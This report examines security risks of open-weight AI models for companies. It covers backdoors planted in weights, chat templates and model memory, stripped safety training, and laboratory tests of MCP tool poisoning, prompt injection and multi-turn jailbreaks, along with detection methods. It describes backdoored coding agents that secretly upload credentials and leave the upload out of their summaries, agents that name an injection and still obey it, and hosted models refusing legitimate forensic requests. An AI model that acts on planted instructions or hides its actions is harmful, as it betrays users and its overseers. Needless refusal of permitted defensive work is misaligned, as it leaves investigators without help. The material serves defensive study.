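Malware in a model file can run when the file is loaded, before the model answers any questions. Once it has run, the company has to replace its keys and examine the machine, because deleting the file doesn't undo the theft of credentials. Converting the file to safetensors would remove the code but preserve any backdoor in the weights, because the format only makes loading safe.

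A backdoor is deliberate, and a company that discovers one should stop using the model and review the code the model has already written. Safety training may be weakened deliberately or by accident. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, warns that people can remove safeguards from open-weight models quickly and cheaply. Some publishers do so openly for users who dislike refusals, while a repackager may weaken the safeguards just by compressing the model. A model weakened in these ways has no hidden trigger, so somebody still has to make the harmful request, but at the example company anyone who can file a ticket could do that.

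A model may be easy to mislead even if it has a valid signature and is unchanged since its developer published it. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025) examines how vulnerable open-weight models are to manipulation over several turns, where the attacker works toward the goal gradually instead of asking for it at once. Replacing the company's copy with the official one would not remove this weakness, so the company would have to limit what the agent can do when the model makes a mistake.

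A single download can have more than one of these problems. Someone who removes a model's refusals and uploads the result could also plant a backdoor in it. People who download that version expect it to behave differently from the original, so they may be slow to suspect a backdoor.

### What running a model offline changes

Many companies choose open-weight models to keep their data private. In a 2024 report, the NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications policy, listed this as a benefit, since users can run the models without sharing data with third parties. When Hugging Face investigated an attack on its systems in 2026, the hosted models it tried first refused legitimate forensic requests, according to the security company F5. Hugging Face then analysed its logs on its own infrastructure with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, so the incident data stayed under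 its control.

A downloaded model can keep prompts private because it runs on the company's own machine. The weights contain no connection to their developer, so if the surrounding software sends nothing out, the developer never learns what the company asked.

A backdoor in a model's weights works without a connection to whoever planted it. Because the weights are stored on the company's disk, disconnecting the network doesn't remove the backdoor. Its trigger can arrive in a document or be a phrase that employees already use.

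Isolation limits what a backdoor can do. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of an analyst at a defence agency who runs an open-weight model on an air-gapped network, which has no outside connection. A backdoored model there could not send the analyst's documents to anyone, but it could still leave an important fact out of a summary or write flawed code that the agency later installs on a connected machine.

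The example company is much less isolated than that. Its inference server is in-house, but its coding agent can send email and use the ticket vendor's remote server. A prompt can therefore leave the company by email or through the vendor's server, even if it never reaches the model's developer.

### The Microsoft and NVIDIA paper

In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published *Risk Management for Open-Weight Models in Enterprise*. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026), written on Microsoft's behalf, presented it as a shared taxonomy of risks with evaluations and controls. Markovic reports that it has five categories (cybersecurity, data protection, content, human and AI interaction, and bias), divided into 30 more specific risk types. The categories cover far more than supply-chain attacks, so not all 30 types are ways for an attacker to get in. For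 example, a model can give biased answers even if no one has tampered with it.

The paper's central claim is that "weight openness alone does not determine an AI system's risk". The risk also depends on the model, its use and the safeguards around it. Scovetta adds that open and closed models can share many underlying risks, which take different forms in different deployments. This is plausible because a backdoor in the example company's model, which has access to the programmers' mail, could do far more than if the model only suggested code in a window.

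The paper also acknowledges that anyone who holds the weights can alter or remove the model's safety behaviour, so the provider can no longer enforce its safeguards everywhere. A company that hosts an open-weight model has to supply its own safeguards or go without.

Microsoft and NVIDIA hold that no number of behavioural tests can establish that a model file has not been tampered with. They advise companies to record the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk. By that standard, however well the example company's compressed copy writes code, the company should list its integrity as an open risk unless the repackager signed it.

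IT之家's *助力AI管控* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, reports that NVIDIA announced a testing suite called Model Risk Bench on 1 December. The suite combines risk definitions and evaluation methods with further training to reduce the weaknesses found. The networking company Cisco contributed models and tools for securing code, checking tool calls, protecting personal information and tracing a model's origin.

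*Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026) reports that some of the risks it covers had no public test. Scale AI, an NVIDIA partner that sells further training for open models, built new tests for them. Each test pairs a request the model should decline with a similar, legitimate request it should complete, because a model could otherwise score well by refusing everything. These tests can reveal weakened safety training, but they would catch a backdoor only if a request happened to contain its trigger.

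NVIDIA and Microsoft both have a commercial interest in open-weight models. NVIDIA sells the chips on which many companies run them, and Microsoft sells computing capacity to host them. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that both signed an industry letter in July backing such models. Google and OpenAI also signed, though both offer mostly closed models. Anthropic, which sells closed models, had not signed when Axios published the article. These interests don't make the paper's claim wrong, but a company shouldn't treat the paper as neutral advice on whether to choose open weights.

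### Whether open weights add risk

Much of the public debate concerns what strangers might do with a powerful model. The UK AI Security Institute warns that open release can spread harmful capabilities rapidly and irreversibly. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) likewise treats release as difficult or impossible to reverse. It leaves out loss-of-control risks because it finds no substantial evidence that open release makes them worse than proprietary release does. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) calls it unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones. A company that downloads one more copy hardly affects these dangers to the public, which are separate from the risks to its own security.

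The same property of open weights can both help a company and put it at risk. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five such properties: broader access, more room for customization, the ability to adapt and run the model locally, and the developer's inability to withdraw the model or to monitor its use. Because the developer cannot monitor use, the company's prompts stay private, but no provider will notice if someone uses a stolen login to send unusual requests. The company can also keep using the model without fear that the developer will withdraw it, but nobody can recall a defective copy.

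Companies do not always replace the safeguards they give up. In *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, Maor (2026) writes that organizations are adopting open-weight models for lower costs, privacy and control, while many leave the risks unaddressed. The developers' own testing may not help them much. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four evaluation approaches suited to open weights and reviewed 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

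Provider-run safeguards can also block defenders. Hosted models refused to help Hugging Face with its investigation, and OODA Loop's *Nvidia, SpaceX, Microsoft launch AI safety initiative as OpenAI cyberattack fallout continues* attributes the refusals to guardrails that could not distinguish an attacker from a defender. A company that runs its own model can decide which requests to allow, but it also bears the consequences of bad decisions.

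The ability to inspect an open-weight model is a security advantage, but only for a company that uses it. The company can read the chat template and the loading code, test the model as often as it likes without asking a provider, and observe the model's internal activity. IT之家 reports that Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, is developing monitors with NVIDIA that check this activity for signs of harmful intent. A closed model could also contain a backdoor, and its customers, who usually lack this access, would have to rely on the provider to find it.

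A downloaded model also stays the same until the company replaces it, so earlier test results still apply if the template, settings and server don't change. The provider of a closed model may update or retire it, and the customer then has to repeat its tests. However, a downloaded model keeps its weaknesses too. If researchers discover a better way to mislead it, the company has to find out and respond itself rather than rely on a provider.

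Microsoft and NVIDIA's claim is therefore sound, but it assumes that someone takes over the provider's work. A bank with a security team and documents it cannot send outside may well be safer with an open-weight model that it tests and monitors. A small firm with nobody to do that work will often be safer with a closed model, if it can accept sending its data to the provider. The example company has chosen poorly so far. It gave up the provider's safeguards, then chose a copy that two strangers had altered when it could have started from the developer's own release.

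## Laboratory tests of how easily models and agents are misled

Most attacks on MCP work only if a model follows text it should have ignored. To measure how often this happens, researchers give an agent an ordinary task, such as creating a file. They control one thing the agent reads, perhaps a tool description or a web page, and choose a goal for the attacker, such as getting a planted password sent to a certain address. They run many trials, and the attack success rate is the share in which the attacker achieves the goal.

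Every trial starts with the hostile text already in the model's input, so an attack success rate of 40% doesn't account for how likely a company is to connect a hostile server. The rate also depends on the researchers' choices, so the same model can look safe in one test and very weak in another.

### What counts as a success

In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) built 1,348 test cases around 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers. In each case, the model's input contained a poisoned tool description, the server's real tools and a harmless user request. The researchers recorded the tool call the model wrote but did not run it. They counted an attack as successful only if the model used a legitimate tool to do the harm. If the model called the poisoned tool itself, they counted the attack as failed, because such a call is easier to notice. Those calls made up 18.9% of the failures, though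 few companies would consider them safe.

In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), who work for the monitoring company Dynatrace, let the agent's tool calls run. They planted a secret in a folder and connected the agent to a malicious server and a legitimate one that could read files and send web requests. A program on the same computer simulated the attacker's website and logged what it received. Of 9,215 trials that produced a verdict, 2,113 (22.9%) counted as successful attacks. The secret reached the simulated website in only 255 of those, about 2.8% of all 9,215 trials.

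The 2.8% probably underestimates theft. In 1,067 of the successes, the agent put the attacker's web address into a call to one of the malicious server's own tools, which recorded the call and sent nothing further. A real attacker would control that server and already have whatever the call contained.

Other researchers judge the outcome differently. *When the Manual Lies* (2026) checked the test machine after each run for a trace of the harmful action. *COPEX* (2026) used a fixed check for some attacks and another language model to judge others, which adds the judge's mistakes to the result. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) warns that even a fully reproducible test can report results that depend partly on how the researchers labelled the attack. For instance, a tester might record every call to a tool labelled "malicious" as data theft, including calls that carried no data.

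Some tests include attacks that have little to do with the model. *MCPSecBench* (2025), for example, uses a client with a known bug that lets a malicious server run commands on the user's machine. Whether that attack works depends on the client version, so averaging its results with those for prompt injection would give a number that is hard to interpret.

More attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success. If each try had an independent 1-in-50 chance of working, an attacker who made 100 tries would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are less independent. When Shaikh and Montaruli repeated their whole experiment, 93.5% of the combinations gave the same verdict. Sending the same text again may therefore achieve little, and a persistent attacker would do better to change it.

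### Tests with poisoned tool descriptions

Attack success rates in MCPTox ranged from 5.1% to 72.8% across 20 model settings and averaged 36.5%. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode off had the lowest rate, and OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest. The most effective attacks changed one detail of an action the user had requested, such as the recipient of an email, and worked 46.7% of the time on average. Attacks that made the agent do something extra, such as reading a private key, worked less often. A changed detail may be harder for a model to notice because the rest of the tool call still matches the user's request.

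The models almost never refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in fewer than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, it was usually because the model ignored the planted text. Planted instructions also had to be worded to suit where they appeared. When Wang and colleagues moved another benchmark's instructions from tool results into tool descriptions, the instructions almost never worked. The researchers suggest that an instruction in a description needs to specify when it applies, whereas one in a result is the latest thing the model has read.

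They also found that more capable models were often easier to mislead, because they follow instructions better. Turning on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode raised its rate from 14.0% to 41.8%. Newer results suggest this may not be a general rule. In Shaikh and Montaruli's July 2026 trials, Anthropic's three newest models were all below 2%, while its two older ones were at 12.5% and 14.5%. But Mistral Large 3 had a rate of 43.7%, twice that of Mistral Large 2. Shaikh and Montaruli think each developer's investment in safety training is the most plausible explanation, though they didn't test it directly.

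A model may identify an attack and still carry it out. Claude Sonnet 5 failed in only 10 trials, but in four of them it described the text as a prompt injection and then still made the harmful call. A company that finds such a warning in its logs therefore cannot assume that the agent stopped.

*When the Manual Lies* reports the highest rates. It tested eight models on 32 cases, with five runs of each case. Attacks that tried to run a command succeeded in 15% of runs with Qwen3 32B and 98% with GPT-4o. The agents also completed the user's own request in at least 97% of those runs, so a user would usually have received the expected result and had no obvious reason to look further.

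Not all recent tests found low success rates. *COPEX*, published in October 2026, tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and instructions hidden in files succeeded 53.3% of the time on average. That average includes much older models such as Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, so it is weak evidence about the newest ones.

A model's attack success rate depends partly on how it is tested. DeepSeek-R1's was 70.9% in MCPTox and 3.6% in Shaikh and Montaruli's later trials. The two teams used different attacks and may have used different versions of the model. They also defined success differently. In MCPTox, the model only had to write the harmful call, and the researchers excluded invalid answers. In the later trials, the software had to send the call, so a model that handled its tools badly could count as resistant.

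### The software around the model

*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* compared seven finished applications that contain MCP clients. Huang, Huang and colleagues ran the tests in November 2025 and published the results in March 2026. They tested each application with four poisoned tools, which tried to read sensitive files, log the user's activity, create a deceptive link, and download and run a script.

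| Application | Attacks blocked | Partly successful | Fully successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Code | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Continue | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cline | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Langflow | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Cursor | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Cursor, a code editor, failed all four tests. When the researchers asked it to add two numbers, it read two credential files and passed their contents to the poisoned tool without a warning. Huang and colleagues conclude that Claude Desktop had an attack success rate of 0%, which is correct only if its partial result doesn't count. In that test, the logging tool did not run automatically, but the model could still call it if prompted.

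The table is weaker evidence about the applications than it appears. Four of the seven ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in at least some tests, while Gemini CLI ran a Google model, Langflow ran an older Claude model and Cursor chose among several. Huang and colleagues attribute some of the blocked attacks to the model's refusal, so a different model might have produced different results. Claude Code and Gemini CLI passed the link test by accident, because they run in a text terminal, where the researchers found that the attack could not produce a link. Cursor and Cline ran the downloaded script only after the user had explicitly told them to, which is a much easier attack than one that works without the user's help.

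Shaikh and Montaruli separated the two influences by running the same 18 models through 12 set-ups. Eleven used frameworks, which are libraries for building agents, and one used OpenAI's programming interface directly. They found no framework that deliberately checked tool descriptions for attacks. Nine of the 12 set-ups had overall rates between 23.4% and 26.1%.

The exceptions came from how the frameworks handle tools. Pydantic AI's rate was 16.6% because it refuses to load two tools with the same name, which stopped 14 of the 45 attacks before they reached the model. AG2's rate was 4.6% because it rarely completed the outgoing call that the attack required, even when the model had generated that call. The rate for smolagents was 34.4%, which the researchers attribute to the way it presents tools to the model as Python code. A company that chose AG2 for its low rate could lose the benefit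 if a later version completed those calls more reliably.

The similar averages also hide differences for particular models. For Llama 4 Maverick, the rate varied by 36.5 percentage points across the nine similar set-ups. A company therefore needs to test the model and the framework together.

### The claim about five connected servers

According to a widely repeated claim, attackers succeed 78.3% of the time when five MCP servers are connected to one agent. Dhamsania repeated it in November 2026 and credited Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. That article links to *OWASP MCP Top 10*, a guide by the security vendor Cycode, which also credits Unit 42. Kumar (2026), also titled *OWASP MCP Top 10*, and other websites credit Unit 42 too.

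Unit 42's article on MCP contains no such figure. It covers sampling, a feature that lets a server request text from the user's model. The researchers built a malicious server for one coding assistant and demonstrated three attacks. The server used up the victim's paid allowance with a hidden request for a story, changed how the assistant answered later questions, and got it to write a file without the user's knowledge. The researchers did not measure a success rate or vary the number of servers.

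The figure comes from *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, January 2026). The paper cites a Unit 42 publication on MCP, which may be why the figure was credited to the wrong source. Maloyan and Namiot tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all old models by the end of 2026. Their 847 scenarios used five servers: one each for files, code repositories, a database and the messaging service Slack, and one they had built to attack the others. They then varied how many servers the agent could use, and the attacker always controlled one of them.

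| Connected servers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 47.8% | 58.4% | 67.1% | 78.3% |
| Attacks that spread to another server | Not applicable | 34.2% | 51.8% | 72.4% |

The attacks succeeded 47.8% of the time with a single hostile server, and adding four more servers raised the rate by about 30 percentage points, to 78.3%. The popular version of the claim usually omits the 47.8% figure. Dhamsania's and Cycode's wording also omits that one of the five servers was hostile. The 78.3% figure doesn't apply to an agent connected to five honest servers, although text from outside could still mislead it.

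The study also compared MCP with direct connections to the same tools. Overall, attacks succeeded 52.8% of the time with MCP and 26.4% without it. For attacks that moved from one server to another, the rates were 61.3% and 19.7%. The researchers kept the tools and the planted text the same, so this is reasonable evidence that their MCP set-up made the attacks easier, but not that every MCP client would. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which repeats the results, limits them to the agents, tools and configurations in the study. Maloyan and Namiot didn't publish a figure for five tools connected without MCP, so the 78.3% can't show how much of the danger comes from the protocol.

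A similar figure from another company may have helped the claim spread. In July 2025, Pynt (2025), which sells API security software, reported an "exploitation risk" above 70% with five or more servers, compared with 9% with one, based on an analysis of 281 servers. Exploitation risk differs from the share of attacks that succeed against a model, so the two figures don't confirm each other.

Agents can also carry sensitive data from one server to another during ordinary work, without any attack, and *MCPHunt* (2026) examines this problem. In part of the study's data, the type of route available to the sensitive data accounted for about twice as much of the variation as the choice of model. This suggests that a company with several servers should consider what it has connected as well as which model it uses.

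### Attacks over several turns

In the tests so far, the attacker only plants a text, but an attacker who can talk to the model can also adjust after each answer. *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, a Cisco study published in November 2025, tested such multi-turn attacks on eight open-weight models. Success rates ranged from 25.86% against Google's small Gemma 3 1B to 92.78% against Mistral Large 2. These were two to ten times the rates for single requests. In May 2026, Cisco reported success rates of 7.9% to 88.3% for 15 closed models.

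The best closed model therefore did much better than the best open one, while the worst of each group were close together. The two ranges don't show how much openness itself matters, because the tests were half a year apart and developers could train newer models to resist known techniques in that time. The models also differed in size and purpose. Gemma 3 1B is tiny by current standards, and it may sometimes have "resisted" by failing to write a usable answer. A fair comparison would need models of similar age and ability, tested with the same conversations, number of turns and judge.

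Cisco's tests measure whether a model produces text that it should refuse to write. Such refusals matter a great deal for a public chatbot but much less for the example company's coding agent, where the main danger is a harmful tool call. A model that refuses to explain how to steal a password may still send a settings file to a stranger, because each step looks like ordinary office work.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) used tasks closer to an agent's work. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took turns as attacker and defender, and the attacker won 108 of 945 contests, or 11.4%. In a repeat of two tasks, Opus and Gemini had almost opposite weaknesses. Opus gave away a secret in 30 of 60 contests and Gemini in three, but Gemini accepted forged authority in 26 of 60 and Opus in none. In one contest, Opus refused a direct request for the password and later included it in an explanation.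 A company that picked its model by the overall average could pick the wrong one for its task.

### Chinese, American, open and closed models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured both kinds of failure in its September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In the tests of agent hijacking, CAISI gave agents a task and planted malicious instructions in the material they read. Agents that ran R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model tested, were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents that ran leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

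In a separate CAISI test using a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The hijacking result is more relevant to a company that builds agents, but the ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying rates. "Twelve times as likely" could mean 12% against 1%, or 60% against 5%, which would call for very different precautions.

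CAISI's evaluation is stronger evidence about particular DeepSeek models in 2025 than about Chinese or open-weight models in general, because the models compared differed in much more than country of origin and licence. CAISI is also part of a government that wants American models to win customers abroad, which is a reason to look for outside tests of the same question.

Shaikh and Montaruli's trials are useful here because all 18 models faced the same 45 attacks with the same scoring.

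| Closed model | Success rate | Open-weight model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | Gemma 3 27B | 4.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% | Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% | GLM-5 | 24.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | Llama 4 Scout | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% | Qwen3-Next-80B | 29.8% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% | Ministral 3 14B | 34.3% |
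| | | GPT-OSS-120B | 38.1% |
| | | Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| | | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| | | Llama 4 Maverick | 44.1% |

The closed models do better than the open-weight ones in this sample only because of Anthropic's models, which are five of the seven closed models. The pooled rate across trials is 13.2% for the closed models and 28.7% for the open-weight ones. The other two closed models, GPT-5.5 and Nova Pro, have a pooled rate of 34.1%, which is worse than the open-weight group's.

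The results don't divide by country of origin either. The two DeepSeek models are at opposite ends of the open-weight list, and the American Llama 4 Maverick did as badly as the worse DeepSeek model. The trials also left out some of Claude Fable 5's results, because a content filter at the provider had blocked the request before the model answered. Counting those as successful attacks would raise its rate to 13.5%, though blocking an attack isn't really a failure.

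On this evidence, a company that wants an agent to resist tool poisoning has good reason to prefer one of the newer Claude models to most open-weight models, but not to assume that every closed model is resistant enough.

### From a laboratory rate to a company's risk

Suppose the example company's model follows planted instructions in 30% of laboratory trials. That rate measures only one of the conditions an attacker needs to steal a repository token this way. The hostile text must also reach the agent, the agent must have access to the token and a way to send it out, and any approval step must fail.

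Narrow permissions can stop an attack without changing the model. In Shaikh and Montaruli's set-up, the agent could read the planted secret and send web requests. Without access to the secret, the model might have attempted the theft just as often, but it could not have succeeded. At the example company, blocking unknown websites would still leave email as a way to send data out.

Restricting an agent's permissions helps less when the attack uses an action the agent needs for its job. Changing the recipient of an email was among the most effective attacks in MCPTox, and an agent with permission to send email can usually send it to the wrong person. Limiting outside recipients would help, as would having a person check the address before approving the message.

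Approval works only if people can see what they are approving. Huang and colleagues found that users of Claude Desktop had to scroll sideways in the approval window to read the full contents of a call, so stolen text could be hidden in the part they didn't see. Maloyan and Namiot measured the benefit of asking users before data moves between servers, but assumed that users would review each request carefully, which they acknowledge many may not do.

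The laboratory rates are most useful for comparing models under the same conditions. A 30% rate doesn't mean that 30% of attacks on the company would succeed, and broad permissions aren't made safe by a rate of 0.4%. To learn about its own risk, the company would have to repeat the attacks on its own agent, with its real permissions and approval windows, and count how often the agent leaks a planted fake credential.

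## Laboratory tests of hidden behaviour in open-weight models

To study backdoors, researchers alter a model or one of its files, then measure how often the hidden behaviour appears when the trigger is present, whether the model still does ordinary work as well as before, and whether any check detects the change. In tests of prompt injection, they leave the model as its developer released it and control only some of the text it reads.

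A careful experiment compares the original and the altered model, each with and without the trigger. Running the original model with the trigger shows whether the trigger affects a model that has no backdoor. The altered model is also run without the trigger to measure how often the backdoor activates by accident, because a backdoor that activates on ordinary requests will probably be noticed.

### A command that waits for a date

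In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built coding agents that behave normally until a chosen year and then try to steal credentials. The researchers, who work for the company Armada, fine-tuned two small Qwen3 models (4 billion and 8 billion parameters) to carry out software tasks by writing operating system commands. Each model's input included the date. The agents wrote only the command the user needed if the year was before 2026, but added a second command to upload the user's credentials if it was 2026.

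The team made six altered versions and gave each one 1,000 requests with the trigger and 1,000 without it. The versions issued the hidden command in response to 99.6% to 99.9% of the triggered requests and at most 0.6% of the others. They nearly always issued it alongside the command the user wanted, and none of their replies mentioned it. When an unaltered model had the same upload in its history, it mentioned the upload in over 90% of its replies. A user who reads only the altered agent's summary would therefore not learn about the upload.

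The backdoor caused hardly any drop in quality that might alert a company. On ordinary requests, the altered models chose the right command 88% to 90% of the time, compared with about 88% for a control model that the researchers trained on the same conversations without the poisoned half. The original Qwen3 models chose the right one only 57% to 60% of the time, so a company would have had good reason to choose an altered version.

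Safety benchmarks didn't distinguish the altered models from the control either. The benchmark questions don't contain the trigger, and the altered models scored higher than the control on one benchmark.

The team also varied the training data over 161 runs. Whether the model learned the backdoor depended on the number of poisoned examples, while their share of the data made no consistent difference. A company that fine-tunes a model on public datasets therefore can't rely on its own clean data to dilute any poisoned examples in them.

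### Three ways to catch the hidden command

The first method that worked was inspecting commands before they run. A small classifier rates each command as safe, warning or critical. Critical commands go to a language model, which reads the conversation and judges whether the user's request justifies them. In a test on 10,007 commands, this monitor caught every hidden upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate commands. At that rate, a team whose agents run 10,000 legitimate commands a day would get about 173 false alarms a day. The monitor added about half a second per command on average.

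The classifier alone took only four milliseconds, but it flagged more than 16% of legitimate commands. Adding a judge helped only if the judge was good enough, and the smallest one the researchers tried let through two uploads that the classifier had caught.

The perfect detection rate applies to one malicious command, repeated in many conversations. Encouragingly, the classifier had never seen that command in training. But the command uploads credentials to an outside address, which is fairly conspicuous. The monitor might do much worse against a backdoor that changes the recipient of an email the user asked the agent to send.

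The second method requires a copy of the model but not the trigger. A setting called temperature controls how random a model's output is. When Pallakonda and colleagues set it very high, the altered models wrote the hidden command in 2.1% to 4.1% of ordinary requests, even though the date did not match the trigger. The control never wrote it in 12,000 trials. At the lowest of these rates, a defender who ran 1,000 harmless prompts could expect to see the hidden upload command about 20 times.

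The researchers found those uploads by searching for the exact text they had planted. A company wouldn't know what to search for, so it would need a program that can recognise an unfamiliar command as dangerous. The monitor's classifier might do this, but the researchers didn't test that combination on other commands.

The third method compares weights. Since harmless fine-tuning also changes weights, the researchers measured how much the weights of the altered model and the control each differed from the original's. By their measure, the altered model differed 2.2 times as much as the control at the smaller size and about 1.5 times as much at the larger one.

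To use this method, a defender has to train a clean control model with the same recipe as the suspect one. A model hub might be able to do that, but few customers could. The defender also needs an accurate account of how the publisher trained the model, and a publisher who planted a backdoor has a reason to lie about it. For the example company, the command monitor is the most practical of the three methods because it needs no information from the publisher.

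### Backdoors in the chat template

An attacker can also plant a backdoor without changing the weights. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, first published in February 2026, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues altered only the chat template, so that it added a hidden instruction to the model's input when a chosen phrase appeared in the conversation. This works because an ordinary model already follows instructions that reach it this way.

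The attacker only has to be able to republish a model file, and needs no training data or access to the company's systems. When the phrase is absent, the altered template produces exactly the same text as the original, so ordinary testing can't reveal a difference in the model's behaviour.

The researchers, from Pillar Security and Fujitsu, tested 18 models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. They used the hidden instruction to make the models give plausible but wrong answers to factual questions. Average accuracy fell from about 90% to 15%. Either the phrase or the altered template alone changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on average. Results were similar across four inference programs, so switching programs would not have protected a company.

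The researchers then tried the attack on OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, using a 14-billion-parameter coding model with an altered template. In five trials without the trigger, the agent built a normal web application. In five other trials, a developer's request for improvements contained the trigger, an everyday phrase. The agent made the improvements but also added a link to a script on the attacker's server, which its explanation didn't mention. When someone opened the finished application, their browser ran the script and sent the attacker login data, including a token for the developer's coding environment.

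Five trials can show that an attack works, but they give only a rough estimate of its success rate. Even five successes out of five would be compatible with a true rate of about 50%. The small number matters less for the trials without the trigger, because the model then receives the original text.

Larger tests produced more varied results. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks such as banking and travel booking, the altered template achieved the attacker's goal in 69% of cases with GPT-OSS-20B, 61% with an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model and 19% with Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, the rate never exceeded 0.8%. In most cases where the attack failed with Qwen3-8B, the model concentrated on the user's task or ran out of room for its reasoning, so its low rate doesn't seem to reflect caution.

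Defences against prompt injection had little effect because they target text from users and tools, whereas the template's instruction looks like it came from the company. On a second benchmark, one defence reduced the Mistral model's rate from 83% to 36%, but the agent then failed all of its ordinary tasks.

Fogel and colleagues uploaded several files with the altered template to Hugging Face and later removed them. The site's security scans raised no warning. Those scans check for malware and unsafe file formats, whereas the altered template was a short piece of ordinary template code. The team also wrote a tool that automatically compares a template with the original developer's version.

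The researchers consider this comparison impractical at scale because every legitimate change would raise an alarm. That seems manageable for a company with only a few models, and perhaps even for a hub. In April 2026, the team counted over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face but only 3,130 distinct templates, so reviewers would not have to read each file separately.

### Backdoors in the weights

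Other researchers changed the weights and found that some backdoors are very reliable while others don't work at all. Zhang and Pei built one of the reliable ones in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (April 2026). Their agents could read stored information about the user and send requests to outside websites. When a question contained certain words from its subject area, the altered model looked up the user's details and sent them to an attacker's server in a request disguised as a search.

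The backdoor fired in 94.3% to 98.8% of triggered requests across three models with 7 billion to 20 billion parameters, and by accident on at most 1.2% of general questions. The models' scores on a conversation benchmark fell by less than 1%. In tests, two products that filter search results for hidden instructions failed to prevent the theft, because they inspect the text a search returns and the stolen data was in the outgoing request.

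Zhang and Pei estimate that an attacker could collect nearly eight out of ten personal details over five turns of conversation. They calculated this figure from the measured rates and assumed that the user answers every follow-up question, so it is an upper limit. They recommend, but did not test, restricting which sites an agent can contact and separating the tools that read private data from those that send data out.

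*BadEngram* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), from the same team as the chat-template study, shows that a backdoor can also be placed in the built-in memory of some recent models. This memory is a large table of learned values that the model looks up when it reads particular sequences of words. The researchers altered only the memory and the parameters that control its use. In a very small test model, with 14.2 million parameters, the backdoor fired 96.6% of the time. Restoring the original memory values reduced the rate to almost zero, which confirmed that the backdoor depended on the altered values.

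Researchers then added a backdoor to Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a 176-billion-parameter model released in August 2026, by changing 0.019% of its parameters. With the trigger, the model complied with 47.8% of the harmful requests in one test set and 64.0% in another. Without it, the model complied with less than 1% in both. The altered model answered 84 out of 100 ordinary factual questions correctly, compared with 87 for the original. The backdoor in this large model reduced refusals and did not involve tools, so the result is only weak evidence that a similar change could make an agent steal files.

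Fogel and colleagues detected the change to the large model by checking its files against a list signed by the publisher. Their program accepted the original and rejected the altered copy. A check that left out the memory component would have missed the change. The signature offers no protection if the publisher planted the backdoor before signing.

In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026), who works at Microsoft, tried to plant outputs by directly editing small numbers of weights in models with 124 million to 31.3 billion parameters. Many attempts failed. At the first settings tried, 8 of the 18 models produced the planted output exactly, though a few of the other runs were incomplete. A longer output in the form of a tool call worked in only 3 of the 10 models in the main comparison.

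The side effects also varied between models. In Microsoft's Phi-2, editing roughly 5,600 of the 2.78 billion parameters was enough to plant a short marker word, and the edit did not change the model's most likely next word at any position tested in eight ordinary prompts. In Phi-4-mini, the backdoor worked but made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text, so users would probably have noticed.

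Compression sometimes disrupted the backdoor. Tanveer rounded the weights of three models that had reliably produced the planted output, and afterwards none of them produced it in full. But Tanveer simulated the rounding instead of using the standard compressed formats, so a company shouldn't rely on compression to remove a backdoor. Whoever repackages a model could also add a backdoor while compressing it, which Pallakonda and colleagues consider especially effective because many people who run models locally use compressed copies.

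Two security companies have demonstrated backdoors in models that write code. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes how Mada altered five open-weight models for AISLE so that they would insert harmful code into the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The models inserted the code in every kernel edit tested but behaved normally on the other tasks Mada tried.

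ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned* includes a recording of the Codex CLI demonstration, which used a 7-billion-parameter model. A recording can't show how often the attack works. Abliteration removes a model's ability to refuse and takes little computation. ProjectDiscovery considers it the most common reason people download modified weights without checking them. According to Markovic, the company needed only an open model, a public dataset and a rented graphics processor, so one person could probably afford to build something similar.

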